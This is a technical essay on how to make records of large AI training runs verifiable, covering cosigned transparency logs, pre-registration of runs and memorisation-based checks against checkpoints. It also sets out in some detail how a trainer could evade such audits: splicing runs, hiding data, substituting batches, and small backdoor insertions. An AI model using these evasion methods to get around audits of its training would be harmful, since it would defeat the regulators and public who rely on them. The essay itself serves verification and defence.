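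Suppose there are n cosigners and readers require at least t signatures. To maintain two versions, a dishonest operator needs t signatures on each. Colluding cosigners will sign both. An honest cosigner will sign only one, but the operator can divide the honest cosigners into two groups and show each group a different version. With c colluders, the operator can therefore collect 2c signatures from them and n − c from the others, and needs 2t in all:

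2c + (n − c) ≥ 2t, so c ≥ 2t − n

If a log has 15 cosigners and each version needs ten signatures, at least five cosigners must collude with the operator to get two conflicting versions signed. If the honest cosigners compare tree heads with each other before signing, they all sign the same version, and the operator needs ten colluders to get the other one signed.

| Signatures required, out of 15 | Colluders needed if honest cosigners do not compare heads | Colluders needed if they do | Cosigners that can be offline |
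|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

With a threshold of seven or lower, the operator can equivocate without any accomplice. A threshold of 15 gives the strongest protection, but then one broken machine stops readers from accepting new entries. The count of possible accomplices should treat cosigners under one authority as a bloc. If one government controlled five of the 15, those five would be enough to let the operator equivocate at a threshold of ten, while a threshold of 11 would require two more.

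### Dating a checkpoint from both sides

If the invented run starts at midnight on 1 March and each step takes five seconds, the segment that leads to checkpoint 500 runs from 21:03 to 22:27 on 29 March. The trainer hashes the checkpoint and submits the entry, and at 22:40 the cosigners sign a tree head that includes it. Nobody could have computed the hash without the checkpoint, so it existed by 22:40, provided the cosigners' clocks were accurate.

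To show that an entry was written after a certain time, the trainer can include an unpredictable value made public at that time, such as the hash of the newest block in a public blockchain. If entry 500 contains a value released at 21:00, the trainer wrote the entry after 21:00.

The checkpoint could still be much older than its log entry. A trainer could train a model in secret, wait a year, and publish the old hashes one by one with fresh random values, as if the run were taking place now. Haber and Stornetta wrote that if time can pass between making a document and stamping it, a timestamp is evidence only that nobody has backdated the document. To show also that the document is no older than its timestamp, the stamping has to be part of making it. Their example is a telephone exchange that cannot connect a call until it has received data from the previous call.

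Training can work the same way. At 21:03 the trainer uses the random value from 21:00 to shuffle the 1,000 batches set aside for the next segment. The weights at the end of the segment depend on that order, so the trainer cannot have computed them before 21:00. Together with the tree head, this shows that the trainer made checkpoint 500 between 21:00 and 22:40, a 100-minute window for a segment that takes 83 minutes.

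The earlier limit holds only if the machines used the shuffled order, which a verifier has to confirm by replaying some of the steps. The replay can detect a different order only if that order changes the weights by more than the rounding noise the verifier tolerates. The later limit needs no replay because it follows from the hash and the tree head alone.

### Which events to enter, and when

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) criticises tamper-proof logging for focusing on how to protect records and neglecting which events they must capture. Ojewale and colleagues do propose a list of events, which for pretraining includes the approval to begin a large run and any exemption granted for a particular data source. The training events they name do not include a return to an earlier checkpoint.

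The trainer has to record these events as they happen because nobody can reconstruct a training run's history afterwards, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out. Trainers usually keep this history in experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases, which plot error curves and store settings. But *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) observes that the person who ran the experiment controls these tools and can edit the logs or choose which runs to share.

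Each entry in a public log for the invented run could contain the hashes already in the run's own chain.

| Event | When the trainer submits it | What would go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Before the first step | An abandoned run would leave no trace |
| Checkpoint | Within 15 minutes of saving | The trainer could revise recent history |
| Change of data or settings | Before the first step that uses it | The trainer could present an improvised change as part of the plan |
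| Restart after an interruption | Before the first new step | A gap in the times would have no explanation |
| Rollback | Before the first step from the older checkpoint | The discarded stretch could disappear |
| Branch | Before the branch's first step | The trainer could hide versions that turned out badly |
| End | Within a day of the last step | Nobody could tell an abandoned run from a paused one |

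The run would produce 1,000 checkpoint entries. If it stopped as often as the 70-billion-parameter run in the Apertus 1.5 report, restarts would add another 129. This load is trivial, since Crosby and Wallach's prototype could take in 1,750 events per second on one processor core.

The deadlines matter more than the volume, because the trainer can still rewrite anything not yet in the log. A trainer who submitted entries once a day could revise about 17 checkpoints at a time, while a 15-minute deadline would limit that to one.

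After submission, an entry must also wait for the next tree head. Certificate logs immediately return a signed timestamp as a promise to include the entry. If the entry never appears, the submitter can use the timestamp as evidence against the operator. A trainer could likewise obtain a signed timestamp and continue training without waiting for the tree head. If the log went offline, the run's own chain would preserve the order of events until the trainer could submit them, but their publication dates would be later.

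Even if every entry contains only hashes, its timing reveals information. A competitor who sees a checkpoint every 83 minutes and guesses that each segment covers 15 billion tokens can work out that the cluster processes 3 million tokens per second. At the Apertus speed of 750 tokens per second per chip, that means about 4,000 chips. The competitor could also learn how often the cluster fails, whether the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and roughly when the model will be ready.

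An entry's size can also hint at its contents. Kao, who works for a company that builds AI systems for regulated industries, notes that in medical logs a larger record may indicate imaging data or a long clinical note. He proposes making every record the same size by replacing each field with a hash. In a training log, this would stop readers from recognising a rollback by its long explanation, if the trainer also hid the event type behind a salted hash.

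To hide the timing, the trainer could publish one 32-byte value every hour, whether or not a run was in progress. Each value would be the salted root of that hour's events, if any. A year of these values takes up 280 KB. A regulator could require the trainer to open all 8,760 values and would notice if one was missing. However, the trainer would have up to an hour to revise recent entries, and the public could no longer count runs or tell a busy month from an idle one. That seems a reasonable exchange for a commercial trainer under a national regulator. It would suit a novelist or a customer less well, because they would depend on the regulator to check the values.

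### Registering a run before its first step

Suppose a trainer carries out ten runs, keeps a perfect hash chain for each and publishes only the chain of the best one. That chain contains no evidence of the other nine. If the trainer had to register each run in the log before its first step, the log would show ten starts, and the trainer would have to explain the nine that led to no published model.

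Two recent systems come close to such a rule. K-Veritas, built by Keita and Homan, is a program that researchers put in front of their usual training command. It records the printed results and hardware activity, and sends a hash of the whole session to an independent service, which signs the hash. The service also counts runs, including failed and interrupted ones, so a researcher cannot secretly run the program 20 times and report only the best result.

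K-Veritas registers each run when it ends, so a researcher who dislikes the early results could cut the power before the program reports the run. Registering each run at the start would leave an entry even then. Keita and Homan acknowledge that their count also misses any run carried out without the program.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) requires the researcher to post a full plan of the run, with its data, model design and settings, before training under it. A shared ledger keeps every posted plan along with the verdict on the run, so failed attempts remain visible. The team tested the system on models with at most 500,000 parameters.

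SciCheck deliberately lets researchers explore as many designs as they like without recording them. They post a plan only when they want a run verified. Nguyen and colleagues argue that nobody knows the right design before trying some. A company could make the same argument about its small experiments, so a registration rule for large models would need a size threshold. If the threshold were 10²³ operations, the invented run would cross it after 16 checkpoints, or about 22 hours.

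A trainer could evade a compute threshold by stopping just short of it and starting a "new" run from the last checkpoint. The rule would therefore have to add up the computation across the whole chain of checkpoints behind a model. It would also have to prevent a trainer from registering 100 starts with different data and choosing one later. Requiring a first checkpoint by a deadline after each start, and a log entry when each run ends, would make the unused registrations easy to spot.

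Someone also needs to enforce the rule. *The Architecture of Accountability*, a talk from Google's open-source security team (Blauzvern, 2026), argues that a logged claim is useful only if somebody can verify it and somebody else can act when it is false. The owner of a website can recognise a certificate she did not request, but nobody outside a company is similarly placed to notice that a training run is missing from a log.

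Laurie and colleagues expected that browsers would eventually reject any certificate that was not in a log, which would leave issuers little choice but to log their certificates. Customers, cloud providers or regulators could likewise refuse any model whose training run was not registered before it began. Because a trainer can't know in advance which run will succeed, it would have to register every run that might lead to a product. Refusing unregistered models would not penalize a secret run whose model the company never intends to release.

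### What exists in late 2026

Transparency logs are in everyday use for other kinds of software. Blauzvern lists the log of the signing service Sigstore, the checksum database of the programming language Go, and a firmware log for Google's Pixel phones. WhatsApp, Signal, Apple and Proton Mail use related systems for their users' encryption keys. Models have begun to appear in such logs too. LF AI & Data, a part of the Linux Foundation, describes storing model signatures in public logs such as Sigstore's Rekor. These entries concern finished files and can show that a signature existed by a certain date, but they contain no history of the training.

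Blauzvern lists transparency for AI models under "Future Domains" and mentions training logs there as a protection against poisoned data. As of late 2026, the research literature appears to contain no example of a developer recording the events of a large training run in a public log during the run. A company could be doing this without having written a paper about it, but few people would compare tree heads for a log that outsiders have not heard of.

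K-Veritas, which has a public registry of signed sessions, is the closest working example. One published record covers a 15-million-parameter language model that trained for 2 hours and 23 minutes. A single service signs these records, so anyone who stole its key could produce valid records of runs that never took place. Keita and Homan want several independent services to share the signing. They also want scientific conferences to require such records, which they estimate would take three to eight years from the first voluntary use.

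Conferences currently ask for much less. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying machine-learning research, reports that the computer-vision conference CVPR introduced optional uploads of Weights & Biases logs in 2026, mainly to learn how much computation authors had used. It proposes that authors submit experiment logs with their articles. By then the training is over, and the authors have had time to choose which runs to include.

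Cosigning is less settled than logging. RFC 9162 describes defences against equivocation as still under development and leaves them out of the standard. The operator of a training log would therefore have to recruit its own cosigners and persuade readers to agree on a threshold. Each cosigner would have little technical work, since it has to store only one tree head and check less than 1 KB of hashes at a time. It would be harder to find 15 organisations that a trainer, its competitors and a foreign government all accept as independent.

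## What an intact record proves, and what it leaves open

Suppose the trainer of the invented run has chained all 1,000 checkpoints, signed the data manifest, submitted every entry to a public log on time and recruited 15 independent cosigners. Two years later, a verifier downloads the released model and the record, recomputes the hashes and finds no mismatch. The trainer claims that the record describes how the model was made. The argument from the intact record to that claim needs six premises, and the hashes and signatures support only four.

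| Premise | What it states | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | No entry has changed since the trainer committed to it | The hash chain, once outsiders hold a later hash |
| Timing | The trainer committed to each entry when it claims to have done so | Cosigned tree heads |
| Single history | Everyone saw the same entries | Consistency proofs and enough honest cosigners |
| Correspondence | The entries describe what the machines did | Nothing in the record |
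| Completeness | Nothing that shaped the weights is missing | Nothing in the record |
| Release | The released file is the last recorded checkpoint, or follows from it by recorded steps | A matching hash, or a repeat of the conversion |

Correspondence, completeness and release would be enough to establish the trainer's claim for the verifier's copy of the record. Integrity, timing and single history matter because the verifier usually examines the record well after it was written. If an auditor watched the trainer write entry 500 and confirmed it, integrity lets the verifier rely on that confirmation two years later. Single history means the auditor and the verifier see the same entry.

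Some of these premises are only partly supported. With only a tree head as evidence, a checkpoint could still be much older than its log entry. A hash can connect the last checkpoint to the released file, but if the recorded steps between them include fine-tuning, correspondence and completeness are again uncertain for those steps.

Hashes and signatures cannot show that a record matches the actual training run, because they depend only on the bytes that a program passes to them. For example, a trainer can hash a terabyte of random digits with SHA-256 and sign the result as checkpoint 500. Hashes and signatures also cannot show that the record is complete, because a program cannot hash a file it never receives.

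A mathematical proof of each training step would support correspondence, but such proofs are still far too slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes less than a second to prove each update for a network with 10 million parameters. If each proof took one second and the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving each of the invented run's million steps would take nearly two hours, and proving the whole run would take more than 200 years.

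Whether a record's entries are true (correspondence) is a separate question from whether they cover everything that happened (completeness). Suppose that, according to entry 500, the machines trained on 1,000 listed batches. If they trained on all of those and on ten unlisted ones, the entry is true but the record is incomplete. If they skipped the listed batches and trained on nothing else, the entry is false, even though the record omits nothing.

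Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested a record under conditions that no large run could offer. (This is not the Liu who co-wrote *Training Witnesses*.) Liu used reinforcement learning to train small networks on two simulated control tasks. Software logged every action and weight update in a SHA-256 hash chain, along with hashes of the weights before and after each update. A verifying program fed the recorded actions back into the simulator and checked whether every resulting state and reward matched the record exactly.

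Liu concludes that the chain and the exact replay show that nobody altered the stored record afterwards and that the recorded environment can regenerate it. They do not establish that the claimed training procedure produced the record, or that whoever logged the run was honest. The simulator would return the same states if a person or a different network had chosen the same actions. Similarly, rerunning the commands that a language model issued in a practice environment confirms their results but not who issued them. Liu's networks were tiny, but the limit applies at any size because it follows from what the checks compare. Recomputing the weight updates is a stronger test.

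### Four intact records

A trainer could lie from the first entry by listing a licensed corpus in the manifest while training on a pirated one. The logging program hashes batches from the licensed corpus, saves the real checkpoints and submits every entry within 15 minutes. The cosigners sign because they see a log that only grows. Integrity, timing, single history and release all hold, but every entry about the data is false. A verifier could expose the lie by replaying a segment, because training on the licensed batches from checkpoint 499 would not produce checkpoint 500.

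Moving the logging from the trainer's software into the chips would not by itself prevent such a lie. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips save copies of the weights held in their memory and record the hashes. In this design they do so at random moments, because a trainer who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand.

In the next case every entry is true, but the trainer owns 10,000 chips and the recorded run uses only 4,096. During the same eight weeks, the other 5,904 chips train a second model in an unrecorded run that uses 1.4 times as much computation as the recorded one. If the second run has no influence on the released model, all six premises hold and the trainer's claim about that model is correct. A rival state still cannot tell whether the company stayed within an agreed limit, because the limit applies to the whole company,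 while the record covers only one model. Shavit's method for showing that a forbidden run did not happen relies partly on establishing which runs did. That requires compute accounting, which is possible only if the verifier knows about all the chips.

The team might also use the second run to choose the first run's learning rate, filter its data or decide when to stop it. Nguyen and colleagues accept a similar gap in SciCheck by leaving exploration unrecorded. Everything that informed a choice of settings indirectly shaped the weights, and no record could contain all of it. A rule therefore has to define what a complete record must include. It might require a record of every model whose weights or outputs entered the run, but not of experiments that the team only learned from.

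Another trainer enters the hash of an already trained model as entry 0 and describes it as the hash of random starting weights. All 1,000 segments after that are recorded accurately, so the record would pass even full re-execution from the declared start. The data used to train the starting weights would stay hidden.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) argues that a training log that passes verification at every step is valid proof of the training data only if the initial model was random. Checking the starting weights against the declared seed should take minutes for 70 billion random numbers. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so the verifier has to check the base model's record instead. If the base model has no record, the verifier can confirm how the fine-tuning was done but knows very little about the earlier training.

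The last case involves no lie. Suppose a rule forbids training on texts about breaking into computers. Another company trains a model on such texts, and that model writes a billion tokens of programming exercises. The trainer of the invented run adds the exercises, which make up less than 0.01% of the data, to the manifest and names the model that wrote them. Every entry is true, the list of data is complete and the released file matches the record, but the new model may have learned from the exercises much of what it would have learned from the forbidden texts.

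The gap is in the rule, so better cryptography would not close it. A stricter rule could cover every model whose output entered the data, including models that only scored answers during reinforcement learning. The trainer would then have to present each teacher's record, and the record of any model that taught that teacher. In the best case, the search ends with text that people wrote. It may well end sooner, with a model that has no record or a web crawl full of text from models that nobody can identify.

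### Proving use and proving absence

Suppose a novelist asks whether the invented run used her book. If it did, the trainer can prove that the book is in the manifest and point to a segment that contains one of its chapters. A verifier can replay that segment in about 5,600 chip-hours, a thousandth of the run's compute. To show by the same method that the run never used the book, the verifier would have to replay all 1,000 segments, because a single hidden step that used it would make the claim false. The verifier would also have to account for the starting weights and for every model that generated any of the data.

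How much checking a claim needs also depends on the trainer's motives. Hardly any company would invent a record of training on a pirated novel, so an admission is believable without much checking. Choi and colleagues consider trainers who claim to have used more data than they did. A company might be tempted to do this with examples meant to make a model safer, because it would make the company look good. A verifier should check that kind of claim as carefully as a denial.

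A trainer's denial is easier to test when it concerns a specific text. The novelist can name her book, so a verifier can test whether the model has memorised passages from it. But if the trainer says that nothing outside the manifest went into the training, the verifier has no particular text to test for. Choi and colleagues concede that their memorisation tests miss undeclared data for this reason.

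A true denial also doesn't rule out that parts of the novel were in the training data. If the trainer removed the novel but kept reviews that quote whole pages of it, the novel's hash would be absent from the manifest, but many of its sentences would still be in the data.

Liu and Sharma say that their system gives exact answers about data that a run used and data that it did not use. The answers about unused data depend on two assumptions from outside the record. The first is that the verifier has the complete starting weights and optimizer state. The second is that the trainer cannot imitate, copy or alter a protected program that runs on the trainer's own machines and helps write the record. Anyone who doubts the second assumption has no reason to accept an exact answer about unused data.

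### Different data, the same weights

Even a complete set of checkpoints does not determine which data produced them. In the simplest form of training, each step averages the adjustments computed from the examples in a batch. Different batches can produce the same average adjustment, just as 2 and 8 have the same average as 4 and 6.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines what this means when a person asks a company to remove the influence of her data from a model. It proves that, however small the verifier's tolerance, a trainer could replace some data sets with another that shares no examples with the original, without changing any checkpoint. The proof assumes that the trainer can choose the batch size and draw as many new examples as it likes.

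They also ran an experiment on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For training steps that used a particular image, they found batches without that image that produced almost the same weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights differed by about 10⁻⁶. They present these as initial results.

If a trainer listed the substitute batches in its log, the log would pass any check with a looser tolerance than that. It would show that the model could have been trained without the image, but not that it was. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the weights nor the training log can prove that a data point was not used in training. A company can at most claim that it ran a certain procedure and let outsiders examine how it did so.

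Suliman and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently exploit this. They measured how much the results of honest repetitions differ for several kinds of network trained on tables, images and text. They then compared this noise with the errors that known substitution methods leave. The errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of honest noise would detect them.

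Suliman and colleagues also asked whether a perfect substitute could exist. For the simplest kind of neural network, there may be infinitely many if pixels can take any value. But real pixel values lie between 0 and 255, and real labels come from a fixed list. They conjecture that finding a substitute within these limits is computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, a much simpler model than any language model.

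Substitution is therefore much harder in practice than Thudi and colleagues' theorem might suggest. But the conjecture is unproven, and the defence depends on a tight tolerance. Suliman and colleagues report that another group would accept no error at all, but they consider this unrealistic when the verifier lacks the original hardware and software. Thudi and colleagues also found that larger batches make close matches easier, and a batch in the invented run contains about 15,000 documents. Before accepting a claim that one document was absent, a verifier would have to measure the honest noise at that batch size and show that replacing a single document would cause a larger difference.

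### Committing before the weights are known

The substitutions that Thudi and colleagues describe require a trainer who already has every checkpoint and can still rewrite the list of data. The logs they studied come from a scheme called *proof of learning*, in which a model's owner uses saved checkpoints and data to prove who trained it. Its designers were guarding against a thief who has only the finished model. Nguyen and colleagues note that, according to later research, an adversary can produce logs that pass the scheme's check with less work than honest training takes.

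A trainer who publishes the root of the data manifest before the first training step has far less freedom to fit the data to the weights, because the weights don't exist yet. Choi and colleagues argue that if the random seed depends on the data, and the checkpoints fit the declared data order better than a random one, nobody could feasibly find a different data set that would also produce those weights through honest training. They acknowledge that someone might find a way to write documents that push a network in a chosen direction whatever its current weights are, though nobody knows how today.

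Commitments during the run restrict a forger further. When the trainer submits entry 500, it doesn't yet know the weights at entry 501 or which segments a verifier will choose to replay. SciCheck makes that choice unpredictable by deriving it from a value that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. In Shavit's scheme, the trainer has to present a training transcript that leads to each hash saved on a chip. Shavit thinks it plausible that a second legitimate transcript for the same hash would be very difficult to find, but he doesn't prove it.

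A record committed on time can still contain false entries, as it did for the trainer with the pirated corpus, but the trainer can't later change them undetected. Suppose an engineer leaves the company in 2028 with a copy of batch 412,300 and says that it came from the pirated corpus. If the record were private, the trainer could rewrite it to fit her evidence. A public commitment prevents this, so she can check the hash of her copy against the original record. If they don't match, a verifier can replay the segment with each version of the batch and see which comes closer to the saved checkpoint. The same procedure protects an honest trainer against a former employee who has made up the batch. If the hashes are salted, the engineer also needs the salt, or a court has to order the trainer to disclose it.

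This matters most for what Shavit calls a covert adversary, a party that breaks a rule only if it can still appear to comply. Such a trainer has to consider everyone who might later leave the company or steal its files, because it can no longer change the record to match what they disclose. The risk of disclosure is a weaker deterrent for a trainer that lets very few people see the real data, or for a government that does not mind exposure once the model is in use.

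### Five claims and the record behind them

A verifier can calculate the computation in a run from the numbers of parameters and tokens, so a true record gives a minimum for the total the trainer used. To get a maximum, the verifier also needs to know about unrecorded runs and the computation used to produce any synthetic data.

Some safety steps are part of training, such as fine-tuning on examples of refusals, and a verifier can treat them like any other claim that the trainer used certain data. Others are tests for dangerous abilities before release. A test does not change the weights, so replaying the training cannot confirm it. But if the record entry contains the hash of the tested checkpoint, a verifier with access to that checkpoint can repeat the test. This would confirm the result, but not that the company knew it when it decided to release the model.

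| Claim | What the record alone shows | What a verifier still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The training data included a document | The trainer had listed the document by a certain date | Evidence that the machines read it, such as a replay of its segment |
| The training data did not include a document | That exact text is not on the trainer's list, if the verifier can search the list | Evidence that the machines read nothing else, and records for the starting weights and for any model that wrote data |
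| The run used a certain amount of computation | The trainer declared that amount | Evidence that the steps took place; for a maximum, an account of all the trainer's chips |
| The run took place on certain dates | Each entry existed by the date of its tree head | Evidence that the checkpoints were no older, from fresh random values that affected the training |
| The company performed a safety step | Someone with the signing key had stated this by a certain date | A replay if the step was training; a repeat of the test, or an auditor who was present, if it was a test |

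## Testing a record against the model without repeating any training

The saved weights contain some evidence of whether the machines read the data listed in a record, which hashes cannot show. A network predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. A verifier with the checkpoints and the declared data can measure this effect using *forward passes*, which run text through the network without adjusting any weights. A forward pass takes about a third of the computing needed to train on the same text.

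### The jump at the next checkpoint

Choi and colleagues compare the network's error on a training item with its average error on text that the trainer held out. The error is called the *loss*, and a lower loss means a better prediction. For an item d and a checkpoint W, they measure memorisation as

M(d, W) = (mean loss on held-out items at W) − (loss on d at W)

The loss on nearly all text falls during training, and the comparison with held-out items removes this general improvement. But some texts are harder to predict than others, so the level of M is weak evidence about a single item. Choi and colleagues therefore also calculate how much M rises from one checkpoint to the next.

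Suppose that, according to the record of the invented run, the machines read a chapter of a novel between checkpoints 499 and 500.

| | Checkpoint 499 | Checkpoint 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss on held-out items | 2.10 | 2.09 |
| Loss on the chapter | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| Memorisation of the chapter | −0.20 | −0.15 |

The chapter is harder to predict than average text, so its memorisation is negative at both checkpoints. The memorisation still rises by 0.05 in the segment where the record places the chapter.

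In 2023, Choi and colleagues looked for such jumps in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart. For each segment of data, average memorisation peaked at the next checkpoint and then faded. The peak also appeared on a second pass through the same data, but it disappeared when they tested the checkpoints against a different random order. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI published along with the exact order of the training data. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the effect became faint towards the end of training, when the optimizer makes smaller adjustments. In the 1-billion-parameter version, it remained clear to the end, even with a sample of 0.1 per cent of the data.

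These are averages over many items. The jumps of individual items vary so much that trained and untrained items overlap, so a verifier has to count across many items. To test the declared order, the verifier finds the median jump at a checkpoint for items from the whole data set, then counts how many items from the declared segment have a larger jump. If the declared order is wrong, about half will. Suppose that 55 per cent will if the order is right. With five items from each of the invented run's 1,000 segments, the verifier would then expect 2,750 items above the median instead of 2,500. A wrong order would produce a count that high less than once in a trillion tries.

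A novelist has far fewer items to count. If her book fills 120 passages and 72 of them exceed the median at the checkpoint named in the record, a count at least that high would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. If the record doesn't mention the book, she has to search all 1,000 checkpoints, and about 18 of them would reach that count by chance. Shuffling makes her search harder, since it may have scattered the passages over many segments.

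### How much of the declared data the trainer skipped

To catch a trainer who claims more data than it used, Choi and colleagues count the items that show unusually small jumps.

Suppose a verifier calculates the jumps of 1,000 held-out items at checkpoint 500 and draws a line above the lowest 100. By construction, 10 per cent of the untrained items fall below the line. Few trained items have such small jumps, so suppose only 1 per cent of them do. The verifier then tests 1,000 items from the declared segment. If the trainer used them all, about ten fall below the line. If the trainer skipped 300, those behave like held-out items and 30 of them fall below it, as do seven of the other 700, for a total of 37. The estimate is

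λ = (share of declared items below the line) ÷ (share of held-out items below the line)

This gives 10 per cent (1 ÷ 10) for the honest segment and 37 per cent (3.7 ÷ 10) for the other. Choi and colleagues treat λ as an upper limit on the share skipped, because some trained items also fall below the line. So a high value is a reason to replay the segment, but it doesn't prove that the trainer skipped anything.

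The calculation assumes that the trainer skipped items at random. A trainer could instead skip only items with near-copies elsewhere in the segment. The network would probably show a jump for those items anyway, so λ would come out too low.

In the GPT-2 experiment, Choi and colleagues left out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment and tested 1 per cent of the data, using 20 random seeds. The estimate consistently separated honest segments from dishonest ones, even when only 5 per cent was missing. The team plots these results but does not report a catch rate. The limit was also close to zero for honest segments of Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but it was too loose to be useful for the 70-million-parameter model.

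### Joined runs and smooth curves

A trainer who wants to hide something that happened early in a run could report the first half of a different run, followed by the second half of the run that produced the final model. The record would then leave out the data from the first half of the final model's training.

Choi and colleagues simulated this by switching between two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint. The distance between successive checkpoints, calculated by subtracting one set of weights from the other, jumped at the switch. A checkpoint normally retains faint traces of several earlier segments, but forward passes showed that the checkpoints after the switch had no trace of the data declared before it.

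The forger can hide the jump in distance by inventing intermediate checkpoints that are weighted averages of the checkpoints on either side of it. In a simulation that ran from the fifth GPT-2 checkpoint to the last, well-chosen averages also kept the held-out loss perfectly smooth. But nobody had trained these checkpoints on the data listed for them, so they lacked the expected memorisation peaks, and a 1 per cent sample was enough to reveal this. Averages between the 67th and 80th checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia gave the same result. The forger could also briefly train each invented checkpoint on its listed data. Choi and colleagues expect this to move the weights far enough to attract attention, but they did not try it.

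A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence, even when the verifier calculates it from the checkpoints, and weaker still when the trainer supplies it. For SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues had a verifier do a reference run and compare its statistics with those of the submitted run, batch by batch, including the loss, the size of the proposed adjustments and the change in the weights. This detected tampering that distorted every step strongly enough. But when a forger reused statistics from genuine training, none of the statistical detectors they tried could tell the forgery from an honest run. They added a check for stretches copied from exactly one pass through the data earlier, but a forger can defeat it by adding a little noise.

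Because of the reference run, verification with SciCheck also takes between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again. For a large run, it makes more sense to calculate the curves from checkpoints the trainer has already committed to.

### Data that is not on the list

Memorisation tests miss undeclared data. In 2023, Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one GPT-2 segment. In one version they added 50 per cent more text from the same source, and in another 5 per cent more from the code-sharing site GitHub. The memorisation test showed no difference in either case.

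The distance between checkpoints did reveal the extra training, which moved the weights further than in neighbouring segments. Replaying the segment from the declared data also ended measurably further from the saved checkpoint than honest repetitions did. In a smaller test on the 70-million-parameter Pythia, Choi and colleagues increased a segment's data by 1/32. Replay still distinguished the altered segments, and the distance between checkpoints visibly spiked for the one in the middle of training.

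In the invented run, 1/32 of a segment is about 470 million tokens, or roughly 4,000 novels. Someone could plant a backdoor with far less text, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments.

A trainer can also hide larger additions from the distance check:

- Adding the same amount to every segment raises all the distances together, so none stands out. The verifier then has to replay a few random segments to learn what the normal distance is.
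- Skipping as much declared data as it adds keeps the distance normal. The estimate λ should reveal this if the share is large, but the smallest share that Choi and colleagues tested was 5 per cent. Replacing 1 per cent of every segment in the invented run would hide 150 billion tokens.
- Using a lower learning rate than reported makes the adjustments smaller. Nobody knows whether a trainer could do this without harming the model.

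In September 2026, Liu and Sharma criticised memorisation tests mainly because they can miss undeclared data. Even if a network has overfitted to all the declared data in the right order, they argue, someone may still have poisoned it with other data. They inserted, removed and substituted varying amounts of training text and compared detection rates. Choi and colleagues' statistical method could not reliably detect insertions. Liu and Sharma's own system, which replays 1 per cent of the updates during training, detected nearly all changes large enough to matter for poisoning.

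Liu and Sharma were comparing a rival method with their own, but their result on this point agrees with what Choi and colleagues had already conceded. The older method still has a practical advantage. Liu and Sharma's system has to run throughout training and relies on a protected program on the trainer's machines, whereas a verifier can run memorisation tests years later without such a program, provided that the checkpoints and data still exist.

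### What 1.3 per cent pays for

Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take as little as 1.3 per cent of the compute used in the original training. For each segment, the verifier samples 1 per cent of the declared items and runs them through two checkpoints. The verifier also runs two more samples of the same size, one of held-out items and one from the whole data set, through one checkpoint each. Each of these four passes takes a third of the compute needed to train on the same items.

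The figure covers forward passes only. Replaying suspicious segments costs extra, and so do the random segments that the full procedure always includes.

| Work on the invented run | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Forward passes for one segment | about 75 |
| Forward passes for all 1,000 segments | about 75,000 |
| Replay of one segment | about 5,600 |

For the price of testing all 1,000 segments lightly, a verifier could replay 13 of them.

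The forward passes might take much less computation than this for a large model. In the GPT-2 experiment, 1 per cent of a segment was about 5 million tokens. In the invented run, 5 million tokens are 0.03 per cent of a segment, and testing that many in every segment would take less than 2,500 chip-hours. Testing so small a share assumes that each item leaves as clear a trace as it did in GPT-2 Small. The traces grew clearer with model size in the Pythia family, but the invented run's batches are 30 times larger than GPT-2's, so each item contributes less to any one adjustment. Choi and colleagues tested no model above 1 billion parameters, so the strength of the effect at 70 billion is a guess.

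### Traces of training order in the finished model

Intermediate checkpoints are often unavailable, and a customer who uses a model through an API doesn't even have the final weights. But the finished model still carries some trace of the training order, because models memorize data from late in training slightly better than data from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on this difference. A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing shows through the new.

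They imagine a developer, Alice, who suspects that Bob's product uses her model. Alice takes passages from her training data and measures the probability that Bob's model assigns to each one. She then calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the passages' positions in her training run. If she shuffled her data at random and Bob's model is unrelated to hers, any correlation is due to chance, and she can calculate exactly how unlikely a correlation that strong would be.

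The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. If the correlation is 0.01, chance would match the result from 10,000 passages about one time in six, and the result from a million passages about one time in 10²³. Alice needs only about a tenth as many passages if she uses an unrelated model's probabilities to correct for how predictable each passage is.

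Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and from OLMo, another openly documented family. In all but six cases, the probability of a coincidence was at most one in 100 million. The three weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. One OLMo model still carried traces of the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, although detecting them took 256 million tokens of queries. The test works even if Bob's service returns only text, without probabilities.

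A verifier can use the same calculation to check whether the model behind an API descends from a recorded run, but only if the record gives the order of the data for at least some documents and that order is random. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a secretive trainer could disclose only the relative order of its Wikipedia articles. Even a million passages of 64 tokens each make up less than 0.001 per cent of the invented run's data. If training had several stages, shuffling within one stage is enough, and the verifier tests only that stage.

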